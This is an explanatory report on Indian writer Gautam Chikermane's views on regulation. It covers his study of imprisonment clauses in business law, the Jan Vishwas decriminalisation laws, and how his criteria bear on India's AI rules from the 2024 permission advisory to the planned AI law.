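# Gautam Chikermane on regulating artificial intelligence in India

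## Who is Gautam Chikermane, and what has he written about artificial intelligence?

Gautam Chikermane is an Indian writer, a former newspaper editor and a vice president of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. He writes mainly on economics, foreign policy and grand strategy, which is how a state combines its economic, military and diplomatic resources to pursue long-term aims. Little of his known work is about artificial intelligence. ORF's AI listings include two articles under his name, one from 2020 and one from 2025. His views on regulation are clearer in his writing on business law, especially *Jailed for Doing Business* (2022), a co-written study of Indian business rules that carry prison terms.

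### Career and institutions

Chikermane worked in journalism before moving into policy research. He held leadership positions at the Hindustan Times, The Indian Express and The Financial Express, and was new media director at the conglomerate Reliance Industries, according to his speaker profile for the April 2025 Delphi Economic Forum in Greece. An older biography from his publisher, Penguin India, also lists him as a board member of the charity CARE India and the Financial Planning Standards Board India.

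The books listed on his Observer Research Foundation profile run from *Five Decades of Decay* (1997) to *India's Grand Strategy* (2024), and none of their titles mentions AI. The most common theme is economic policy. *70 Policies that Shaped India* (2018) covers the seven decades after independence, and *Reform Nation* (2022) follows economic reform from Prime Minister P.V. Narasimha Rao to Narendra Modi. The list also includes a book on the politician Arvind Kejriwal and a co-edited volume on the philosopher Sri Aurobindo. He edited *India 2030* (2021), so the chapters by other people are not evidence of his own opinions.

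At the front of the essay collection *The Making of a Global Bharat* (Pant and Patil, 2024), ORF describes itself as a source of "non-partisan, independent analyses" for governments, business, academia and civil society. It can advise the government but cannot impose rules on companies. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is responsible for India's AI policy and issued the 2024 advisory on AI models.

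Three terms are useful for describing what a ministry like MeitY can do about AI:

- Light-touch regulation relies on existing law, voluntary commitments and guidance, and adds binding duties only where someone has shown a harm. If a chatbot defames a person, for example, that person sues under ordinary defamation law. Voluntary commitments by companies also go by the name of self-regulation, an approach that the Indian government has strongly supported, as Amlan Mohanty notes in a report for the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras.
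- Rules-based regulation sets binding duties in advance, with penalties, for everyone who falls under them. A law might require every seller of AI hiring software to keep records of its decisions, and fine those who do not.
- Prior permission requires government approval before release, so that a developer with a finished chatbot has to wait for a ministry's consent before putting it online.

A rules-based system can include a duty to get prior permission, but it is useful to distinguish that duty from the others. A company can obey a record-keeping rule from the day it launches, whereas if it needs a permit, an official decides when it can launch.

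### The articles on AI

A search for the two AI articles found their titles, dates and subject headings but not their texts, so Chikermane's arguments in them, including any on innovation, risk or the role of government, are unknown. The search covered all of ORF's "AI regulation" tag but only part of its longer AI listings. It covered very little of the Hindustan Times and The Economic Times archives, and none of the Mint or The Times of India archives. This is a large gap because Chikermane is a former newspaper editor, and he may well have written more about AI than these two articles.

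The earlier article, "Supreme Court embraces AI to deliver 21st century process reforms", came out on 20 May 2020, and the Observer Research Foundation filed it under domestic politics and governance, and law and justice. On 15 May, with the COVID-19 pandemic pushing hearings online, India's Supreme Court had unveiled a system for filing cases electronically at any hour, which probably prompted the article. Chief Justice S.A. Bobde said at the launch that virtual courts were here to stay and that the judiciary would eventually settle on "a combination of the new and the old", according to The Week's *Supreme Court unveils e-filing module to facilitate online filing* (2020).

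Bobde also linked the new system to AI, telling the audience that electronic filing was "the basis of a system of artificial intelligence", which could help to organise the courts, categorise cases and automate procedure. The news site ThePrint, which carried the remarks, also reported his view that the judges could have heard the Ayodhya case, a long dispute over a religious site, much faster with such technology. The filing system itself had more modest functions. It let the court check submissions and notify lawyers of defects online, and it handled fees and digital signatures.

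These were Bobde's proposals, and Chikermane may have endorsed all of them, some of them or a different set. His headline is approving and presents AI as a way to reform procedure inside a public institution. That would suit a writer on economic reform, and two weeks later he published another piece titled "COVID-19 could be Modi's reform moment". But approval of AI in a court registry is weak evidence of his views on regulating AI companies. Someone who wants software to sort case files could consistently want strict duties for the firms that sell it, or no new duties at all. The headline is about a court using AI, so we can't infer from it what he thought the state should do as a regulator.

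The second article, dated 21 April 2025, appears under international affairs on the Observer Research Foundation's Hindi pages, with an AI tag. Its title translates roughly as "The way out of upheaval: risk is the new reward". "Risk" could as easily refer to trade, investment or diplomacy as to AI, and an AI tag does not make AI the main subject. The title therefore does not show that the article favours accepting risk from AI for the sake of innovation.

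### AI in his wider work

*India's Grand Strategy*, which ORF published in June 2024, is Chikermane's most substantial recent statement of his views on the Indian state. Chikermane (2024) starts from India's ambition to become a US$30-trillion economy by 2047 while surrounded by hostile neighbours, and argues that the country has lacked an explicit grand strategy. He says India now meets all six conditions for creating one: economic resources, defence infrastructure, political intent, geopolitical maturity, confidence in making trade and investment policy, and administrative competence.

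Technology is not a separate item on that list, but this reveals little about his view of AI, since a strategist could easily treat AI under economics or defence. The last condition is more relevant to regulation, because in it Chikermane credits the Indian state with the competence to carry out an ambitious programme. The six conditions do not settle whether the state should approve software before its release, which does not follow from being able to deliver infrastructure or negotiate trade agreements. Chikermane also wrote an outlook for the global economy in 2024, which ORF Middle East's *Gautam Chikermane* page dates to 18 December 2023 and which does not mention AI in its title.

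The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) has published a good deal on AI regulation, but none of it carries Chikermane's name. Its "AI regulation" tag held 23 items from August 2023 to April 2025, some of them translations, and all were by other people. ORF lists an earlier article, "Government Regulation and the Path to an AI-Driven Future" (April 2022), under Paul M. Cadario. The entry has a blank space where a co-author's name may have stood, but nothing links that space to Chikermane.

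## What does his work on business law say about how India should regulate?

In *Jailed for Doing Business*, Chikermane and Agrawal (2022) argue that India should stop threatening business owners with prison over procedural lapses and keep criminal punishment for serious and deliberate harm. The study is mostly about the penalties for breaking rules and much less about which rules India needs.

His co-author, Rishi Agrawal, is co-founder and chief executive of TeamLease RegTech, the regulatory technology company that supplied the data. The company has a commercial interest in how heavy the burden looks, although the laws it counted are all public.

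### The 26,134 clauses

Chikermane and Agrawal count 69,233 compliances in 1,536 laws. A compliance is a single legal duty, such as filing a return or keeping a register. For 26,134 of these duties, or nearly two in five, the law allows a prison term for a breach. Chikermane and Agrawal call these imprisonment clauses, and they appear in 843 laws.

TeamLease RegTech spent seven years collecting laws and rules from ministries, regulators, municipalities and village councils. A team of 50 lawyers picked out the provisions with prison terms, and a second team digitised them. The authors accept that they may have missed some, since governments do not put every change online.

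The clauses divide as follows between the Union (the central government) and the states:

| Field of law | Union | States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 534 | 17,285 | 17,819 |
| Industry-specific | 2,979 | 1,200 | 4,179 |
| Commercial | 529 | 817 | 1,346 |
| Environment, health and safety | 834 | 345 | 1,179 |
| Finance and taxation | 41 | 888 | 929 |
| General | 75 | 360 | 435 |
| Company governance | 247 | 0 | 247 |
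| All fields | 5,239 | 20,895 | 26,134 |

The states account for four-fifths of the total, and most of their clauses are in labour law, partly because of how the study counts clauses. The Factories Act of 1948 is a central law, but each state writes its own detailed rules under it, and the Act's penalty also covers breaches of those rules. The study counts each state's version separately, so similar duties are counted more than once. The Act and its rules account for 8,682 clauses, about a third of the total.

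The case studies are a better guide to what a single company faces than the figure of 26,134 clauses, which is far more than any one company has to deal with. A small maker of car parts with one plant had 669 duties, 461 of which carried a possible prison term. A larger one, with ten plants in ten states, had 5,796 duties, 4,085 of which did. The share carrying a possible prison term was much lower in finance, at 154 of 784 duties for a small non-bank lender.

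About 87% of the clauses carry prison terms of less than three years, and 207 carry more than ten. These are the terms the law allows, and the study has no figures on how many people courts have jailed. The authors think a jail term is unlikely under one clause, which requires employers to display a summary of maternity law. The study measures the threat of prison, which may be enough for its argument, because an official can use that threat without going to court.

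### How a missed coat of paint becomes a bribe

Chikermane and Agrawal use the term "regulatory cholesterol" for state actions that block the flow of ideas, organisation, money and entrepreneurial spirit. One of their examples comes from section 11 of the Factories Act.

A factory must whitewash or colour-wash the walls, ceiling and partitions of every latrine and urinal once every four months. If it does so after five, it is in breach, even if the latrines are spotless and nobody has fallen ill. The Act sets a general penalty for breaches, large or small, of up to two years in prison for the factory's occupier or manager, which was also the maximum under the Indian Penal Code for causing death by negligence. In Uttar Pradesh the factory must also enter the dates of whitewashing in a register, so a manager who has the work done on time but forgets the register also breaks the law.

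An inspector who notices the gap can report it or ignore it. The rules are so detailed that an inspector can nearly always find a breach, and a manager who could go to prison has a strong reason to bribe the inspector. BOOM, an Indian news site, reported both authors' view that India ended its system of industrial licences thirty years ago and now needs to end the "Inspector Raj", or rule by inspectors.

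Chikermane and Agrawal say small firms suffer most. By their account, a typical small or medium-sized business with more than 150 employees has 500 to 900 duties, which cost it 1.2 to 1.8 million rupees a year. Joining the formal economy can bring more than 400 of them overnight, and they think this is a crucial reason many entrepreneurs choose to stay small. The rules also changed 11,043 times in the three years to the end of 2021, or about ten times a day.

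The evidence is good for the first half of this chain and thin for the second. The duties and penalties are in the statute book. The authors rely largely on anecdotal evidence for corruption, and their cost figures come from an article by Agrawal. They also don't test whether places with more imprisonment clauses do worse. Gujarat has the most of any state, at 1,469, and is one of India's five largest state economies. We can't tell from the count alone whether it would have grown faster with fewer.

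### What they would change, and what should stay criminal

The study makes ten main recommendations, and the central one is to end criminal penalties for all compliance procedures. Late returns, records in the wrong format and miscalculated interest would instead bring a financial penalty of three to five times the cost. A firm that broke the law for profit would lose the profit and also pay three to ten times that amount, or more. Some offences would carry a prison sentence only after repeated violations, and a business could settle others by paying, without going to court.

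Other recommendations concern how officials write rules in the first place. Before creating a rule they would have to:

- define the problem and show with data what market failure or policy objective the rule addresses
- show that the punishment is the cheapest way to fix it
- publish a cost-benefit analysis and respond to public comments.

Lawmakers would then re-examine every imprisonment clause at least once every five years, and clauses written by regulators about every two years. A new committee in the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, would assess the impact of regulations.

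The proposals would still leave rules and some prison terms in place. The authors want prison to remain available for tax evasion, securities fraud, bribery, money laundering, forgery, wilful damage to workers' health or the environment, and criminal negligence that can kill or seriously injure people. They think the long sentences in India's medical waste rules are justified for breaches of some duties, but object that missing a committee meeting can bring the same five-year sentence.

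They put criminal negligence on the list of serious crimes, but then say that prosecutors should look for wilful acts and not "errors of omission". Negligence usually is an omission, so it is unclear whether an owner who never gets round to replacing a boiler's safety valve, but does not intend to hurt anyone, could still go to prison.

Their digital examples raise the same problem. Under the Information Technology Act and its rules, a business that fails to publish its grievance officer's contact details risks a prison term of one to three years, which is hard to defend. But they also list as a mere business compliance the annual review of cyber risks to a "protected system", a computer system that the government has designated as critical. The prison term for missing that review is five to ten years. Ten years seems excessive, but the review is meant to prevent attacks, so it is not paperwork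 in the way that a whitewashing register is.

### The Jan Vishwas laws

Parliament has since passed two laws that move in this direction, both called Jan Vishwas ("public trust"). The first, in 2023, amended 42 central Acts and decriminalised 183 provisions, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. PRS Legislative Research's *The Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Bill, 2022* lists the Environment (Protection) Act and the Information Technology Act among the Acts amended.

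According to an opinion article in The Indian Express (2024), only 113 of the 5,239 jail provisions for employers in central law were removed, or about 2%. The article blamed the method, which was to ask each ministry to volunteer provisions it could do without. Chikermane and Agrawal had warned against going ministry by ministry, because officials would defend their own powers. The two wanted a single law that would override all the others.

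The second law was much larger. The government introduced a bill in August 2025 to amend 17 Acts, but withdrew it after a parliamentary committee proposed going further. It introduced a replacement in March 2026, and Parliament passed it on 2 April. The law amends 784 provisions in 79 central Acts and decriminalises 717 of them, according to News On AIR's *Rajya Sabha passes Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Bill, 2026* (2026).

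Dhariwal (2026), in *The Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Bill, 2026*, describes several changes that resemble the study's proposals. Selling cosmetics in breach of the drugs law used to carry up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 20,000 rupees, or both. The bill replaced this with a civil penalty of 100,000 rupees or three times the value of the confiscated goods, whichever is higher. A business that uses non-standard weights may first get a notice to correct this, and an employer who breaks certain apprenticeship rules gets an advisory, then a warning, then a penalty. The health ministry has kept the distinction between procedural lapses and dangerous offences. The Pioneer's *Union Govt decriminalises minor food drug violations* (2026) reports that record-keeping lapses under the drugs law now lead to administrative penalties, while adulterated cosmetics remain a criminal matter.

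Subtracting 717 from 26,134 does not show how many clauses are left, because a provision in these laws is not the same unit as a clause in the study. The Electricity Act and its rules, for instance, had 558 imprisonment clauses, many of which depended on one general penalty of up to three months. The 2026 bill removed prison for failing to comply with orders or directions under that Act, and a single amendment of this kind can remove many clauses. But both laws amend only central Acts, and much of the total comes from state rules. PRS Legislative Research notes that a parliamentary committee advised the states to make similar reforms.

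The study may have helped the later stages of the reform, but it did not start the process. Bibek Debroy, who chaired the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, cited it (Debroy and Sinha, *Unnecessary and redundant penalties should be taken out of the law books*), and the Carnegie Endowment used its figures in a discussion of the first bill. The Observer Research Foundation has also presented the 2023 law as a sign that well-researched ideas can drive reform. But an article in The India Forum (2025), which calls the first law "an unmitigated disaster", dates the government's exercise to 2020, two years before the study came out. None of these sources traces a particular amendment to the study.

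### Would fines deter serious harm?

A company can budget for a fine more easily than for a manager's prison term. If penalties become purely financial, some firms may decide it is cheaper to endanger workers, customers or the environment and pay the fine when caught.

Whether fines deter violations depends on their size and the chance of getting caught. Suppose a firm saves *G* by skipping a precaution and, if caught, has to give up *G* plus *m* times *G*, as Chikermane and Agrawal propose. If the chance of detection is *p*, breaking the rule is unprofitable only when *p*(1 + *m*) is greater than 1. With *m* at three, inspectors have to catch more than one violation in four; with *m* at ten, more than one in eleven. Both are demanding targets for a state whose enforcement Chikermane and Agrawal describe as weak. The formula also ties the fine to what the firm gained, which may be tiny compared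 with the harm. For example, a firm that leaves out a cheap safety valve saves little but can cause a fatal explosion.

The new laws have drawn related complaints. PRS Legislative Research found that the 2025 bill decriminalised some offences but left their fines unchanged, which reduced the total punishment. Khan (2026), in *Flat Fine Fallacy*, argues that fixed fines betray the equality that the reform promised. Pathak (2026), in *Jan Vishwas Motor Law Changes To Ease Minor Offences From August 15*, reports that when the government eased penalties for minor traffic offences, lawyers welcomed the lighter load on the courts but warned about road safety and victims' rights.

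The lawyers also wanted safeguards against misuse by enforcement authorities. Their concern complicates Chikermane's argument, because officials often impose civil penalties instead of courts. The 2026 law provides for appeals, but a reform meant to reduce inspectors' power could give some of that power to other officials.

Chikermane and Agrawal partly answer the objection about deterrence. They would keep prison for the worst conduct, and they argue that adding criminal clauses does nothing to fix weak enforcement. To fix that, they say, the state needs more capacity and penalties for officials who abuse their position. This is persuasive for the rule on the whitewashing register but less so for duties meant to prevent accidents, and they offer no data on whether firms break safety rules more often without the threat of prison.

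### What this implies for AI

*Jailed for Doing Business* presents the adoption of AI as a consequence of bad labour law. The authors warn that an entrepreneur who risks jail over canteen paint and spittoons will sooner or later replace workers with robots and "power production with artificial intelligence". They make no recommendation about regulating AI.

Someone who holds the study's general principles would probably oppose jailing a developer for filing a safety report late, and would expect a ministry to publish its evidence and a cost-benefit analysis before imposing a new duty. They could also support binding AI rules with large fines, since the study objects to criminal penalties and excessive detail, not to binding rules as such.

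Chikermane's work on business law is a poorer guide to whether AI companies should need a licence. He and Agrawal think strict penalties are more justified in the laws on arms and poisons than in most business law. One of their complaints about the arms rules is that a dealer who misses a weekly data transfer faces the same prison term as someone who exports weapons without a licence, a plainly worse offence. The answer for AI therefore depends largely on how dangerous Chikermane thinks it is, which the study does not cover.

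## How do his views bear on India's AI rules since 2024?

Since March 2024 the Indian government has gone from demanding permission for some AI models, to relying on existing law, to planning a new AI law. A search found no published reaction by Chikermane to any of these steps. None of the commentaries listed on his Observer Research Foundation profile has AI in its title, but the list is incomplete. His criteria for good business rules can still be applied to the government's measures, although the results are inferences and not his stated opinions.

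### From prior permission to a planned law

In an advisory on 1 March 2024, MeitY told intermediaries (services that carry or host other people's content) and other platforms to seek its "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested and unreliable" AI models to internet users (Nachiappan, *India's Nimble AI Approach*, 2024). It also required them to label such models, according to the law firm JSA (*MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models*, 2024). A few days earlier, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the minister of state for electronics and IT, had accused Google's chatbot Gemini of violating India's IT rules (Scroll, *What do a minister's threats against Google's chatbot mean for AI*).

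MeitY wanted platforms to comply immediately and report back within 15 days. Start-ups objected, and Chandrasekhar replied on X that the advisory was aimed at large firms and did not apply to start-ups. The advisory itself contained no such exemption, as AI Spectrum India's *India's MeitY advisory on AI sparks industry debate* points out. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", according to the legal site IPRMENTLAW. On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement.

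MeitY may not have wanted the requirement. For *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) anonymously interviewed 17 officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars. One official suggested that the March advisory resulted from another agency's influence, and Mohanty and Sahu describe MeitY as favouring a light touch. Another official thought MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks of AI.

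In January 2025 a government subcommittee published a report proposing AI governance guidelines. *AI Governance in India* (2025), by ORF fellow Anulekha Nandi, describes the proposal as using existing laws, plus technical tools to help with detection and compliance. According to the Press Information Bureau, MeitY set up a committee that July to draft the final text, with instructions to draw on existing laws and review other countries' approaches.

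MeitY released the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. They contain seven principles, adapted from a Reserve Bank of India framework for AI in finance, along with recommendations, an action plan and practical guidance for companies and regulators. The law firm AZB & Partners (2025) says the guidelines avoid "compliance-heavy regulations". *Decoding the India AI Governance Guidelines* (Mandal, Neema and Jain, 2025) reports that S. Krishnan, the IT Secretary and MeitY's senior civil servant, said at the launch that India had "consciously chosen not to lead with regulation".

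In February 2026, the government amended its IT rules to add binding requirements for synthetic content, defined as AI-made or AI-altered material that appears authentic. The definition excludes routine editing and good-faith educational or design work. Platforms must take down synthetic content within three hours once a court or competent authority flags it. The government has also proposed labels that stay visible for as long as the content is on screen.

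By July Krishnan had changed his position on a wider law. "Probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation," he said, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper, focused on safety, within a month. He wanted a "techno-legal solution" that combines technology with regulation, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

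The consultation paper is late, and the ministry attributes the delay to developments in advanced AI models, as Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December 2026. India therefore has guidelines and rules on synthetic media, but no general AI law and no public draft of one.

### Would the permission rule pass his tests?

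The permission rule would probably fail Chikermane and Agrawal's tests of evidence, cost-benefit analysis and public comment. MeitY put it into force at once, so companies could only object afterwards. The rule was also so vague that an official could call almost any large language model unreliable, since all of them make mistakes. Similarly, a factory inspector can nearly always find a breach of the whitewashing rules. The developer may be in a weaker position than the factory manager, because a factory can keep running during a dispute with the inspector, but a developer can't release a model while waiting for permission.

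Chandrasekhar's exemption for start-ups would not have helped much, because he made it in a post on X and an official could point to its absence from the advisory. Given their concern for small firms, Chikermane and Agrawal would presumably want any exemption to be in the text.

They might still accept a permission rule for some AI models. They make more allowance for strict laws on arms and poisons, and someone who thinks an AI model could help to build a weapon might treat it the same way. But the March advisory was a poor way to control dangerous models, because it decided which models needed permission by how unreliable they were. A chatbot that gets cricket scores wrong would have needed permission, while a thoroughly tested model that is excellent at breaking into computer networks might not have.

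Nachiappan sees the withdrawal of the advisory as a sign of the government's "nimbleness and agility". Chikermane and Agrawal would probably be less impressed, since they count frequent rule changes as a burden on business. Still, scrapping a bad rule after two weeks is much better than keeping it for decades, and their study describes many bad rules that governments kept.

### Would he approve of the 2025 guidelines?

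The guidelines fit Chikermane's views better. MeitY's committee had to examine existing law before proposing anything new, and the guidelines add few duties for companies, with no new permits to obtain or registers to keep.

However, relying on existing law is less attractive if that law is already too burdensome. Some of the prison terms that Chikermane and Agrawal object to come from the Information Technology Act and its rules. Parliament has since removed some of these penalties, but an AI company still has to comply with labour, tax and company law as well as the IT rules. Without a new AI law, the company could therefore face little AI-specific regulation but still bear most of the burdens that the study describes.

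It is also unclear how some existing law applies to AI. Indian law divides digital services into intermediaries and publishers. A chatbot writes its own answers, but in response to a user's request, so it does not fit easily into either group. One lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the definitions were "being stretched too thin". This uncertainty gives officials room to decide who is in breach, the kind of discretion Chikermane and Agrawal want to reduce. Their principles could support a new law on this point, if it were short and clear about which companies owed which duties.

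The guidelines may also do too little about serious harm. Voluntary commitments carry none of the heavy financial penalties that Chikermane and Agrawal propose for firms that break the law for profit. If a company drops a safety test it promised to run, and no law requires the test, the regulator cannot fine it. Chikermane could reasonably like the guidelines as a first step and still want binding duties for the most dangerous models.

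### Objections to his criteria

Few people who work on Indian AI policy dispute that officials should justify a rule before making it. Mohanty and Sahu also recommend that the government tie each intervention to a specific market failure. They cite the IT minister's proposal to intervene in contracts between creators and publishers, and say it is unclear why the government should. The objections below are about what this standard leaves out and whether it suits a fast-changing technology.

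A ministry needs a legal power to stop a company releasing a product, and issuing an advisory does not create that power. AI Spectrum India notes that the March advisory contained mandates despite its name. MeitY's best defence is that the advisory reminded platforms of duties they already had under the IT rules. This works fairly well for the instruction not to generate illegal content, but a requirement to get permission is harder to describe as a reminder. Chikermane and Agrawal's tests don't settle the matter because they concern whether a rule is worth having, and even a permission rule with an excellent cost-benefit analysis would need a law behind it.

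MeitY issued the advisory only weeks before a general election, and it also told AI platforms not to threaten "the integrity of the electoral process", according to Scroll. A full cost-benefit analysis and a round of public comments might not have finished until after the votes were counted. This is a good argument for acting quickly on election deepfakes, but a weaker one for making developers get permission for every unreliable model, since most have nothing to do with elections. MeitY could have issued a narrow rule that expired after the election and consulted on anything permanent. One industry representative warned Mohanty and Sahu that "urgency will create problematic regulation", and the permission rule, which lasted two weeks, is a good example.

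**New risks.** In 2024 Mohanty and Sahu found broad agreement that India did not need a comprehensive AI law, "at least for now". None of the industry representatives they spoke to wanted one. But one group of lawyers wanted a separate law to deal with the unintended effects of using AI across the country, and the academics thought existing laws were badly equipped for new risks. The government has since moved towards that view.

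These risks are hard to address with Chikermane and Agrawal's approach, because they want officials to support a rule with data. There is plenty of data on whitewashing, but there may be none on a kind of accident that has never happened. If officials must wait for evidence of past harm, they will be too late to prevent the first disaster, which could be the worst. A legal expert similarly told Mohanty and Sahu that regulation should be based on risk, because by the time harm can be measured, it "has already occurred".

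A cost-benefit analysis can include harms that haven't happened yet. Officials can estimate how likely an accident is and how bad it would be, using tests of what a model can do as evidence. These estimates are very uncertain, and a ministry could choose numbers to justify a rule it already wanted, but publishing them would at least let other people challenge them. Chikermane and Agrawal don't say how much evidence they would need to justify regulating against a rare but catastrophic harm, which matters more for AI than most of what they do specify.

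Chikermane and Agrawal's argument about the burden on small firms resembles the industry's claim that regulation stifles innovation. One scholar interviewed by Mohanty and Sahu called that claim a "convenient oversimplification" that benefits incumbents. Both sides could be right about different rules. A duty that costs every developer the same amount is hardest on the smallest, but a law could avoid that burden by applying strict duties only to the largest models, which would cost a start-up nothing unless it built one.

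In *Moving Horizons*, three of Chikermane's ORF colleagues, Samir Saran, Anulekha Nandi and Sameer Patil, propose a risk-based framework for AI, though this is not evidence of his own view. Risk-based rules impose stricter duties where AI could do more damage. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. Mohanty and Sahu call the risk-based approach the most popular, and say that India's IT minister and several large technology companies support it.

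Like *Jailed for Doing Business*, a risk-based law treats serious dangers differently from minor ones. But it sorts products before anything goes wrong, while Chikermane and Agrawal mostly sort offences afterwards. They would probably object that sorting products creates its own paperwork. Someone has to decide that a hiring tool is high-risk and a music recommender is not, and companies will spend money arguing for a lower category. General-purpose models make this harder because the same model can do both jobs. One expert compared regulating AI to "regulating operating systems".

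Regulating particular uses is part of the answer, and a senior MeitY official has said the government prefers this approach. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans would have duties that a student using it for homework would not. But this approach does not deal with a model that is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, so the developer of such a model would have to bear the duties. Chikermane and Agrawal's principles are compatible with such duties, provided that the law sets a clear threshold and does not impose jail terms for late paperwork.

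**The government's own AI.** An activist told Mohanty and Sahu that the state's use of AI needs "immediate intervention" because it is more likely to affect people's legal rights, and called for a review of facial recognition in public services. *Jailed for Doing Business* offers little help here because it is about how the state treats companies. It recommends penalties for officials who abuse their position, which would cover an official who deliberately misuses a facial recognition system. Such penalties would not obviously help someone the police arrest because an official trusted a false match in good faith.
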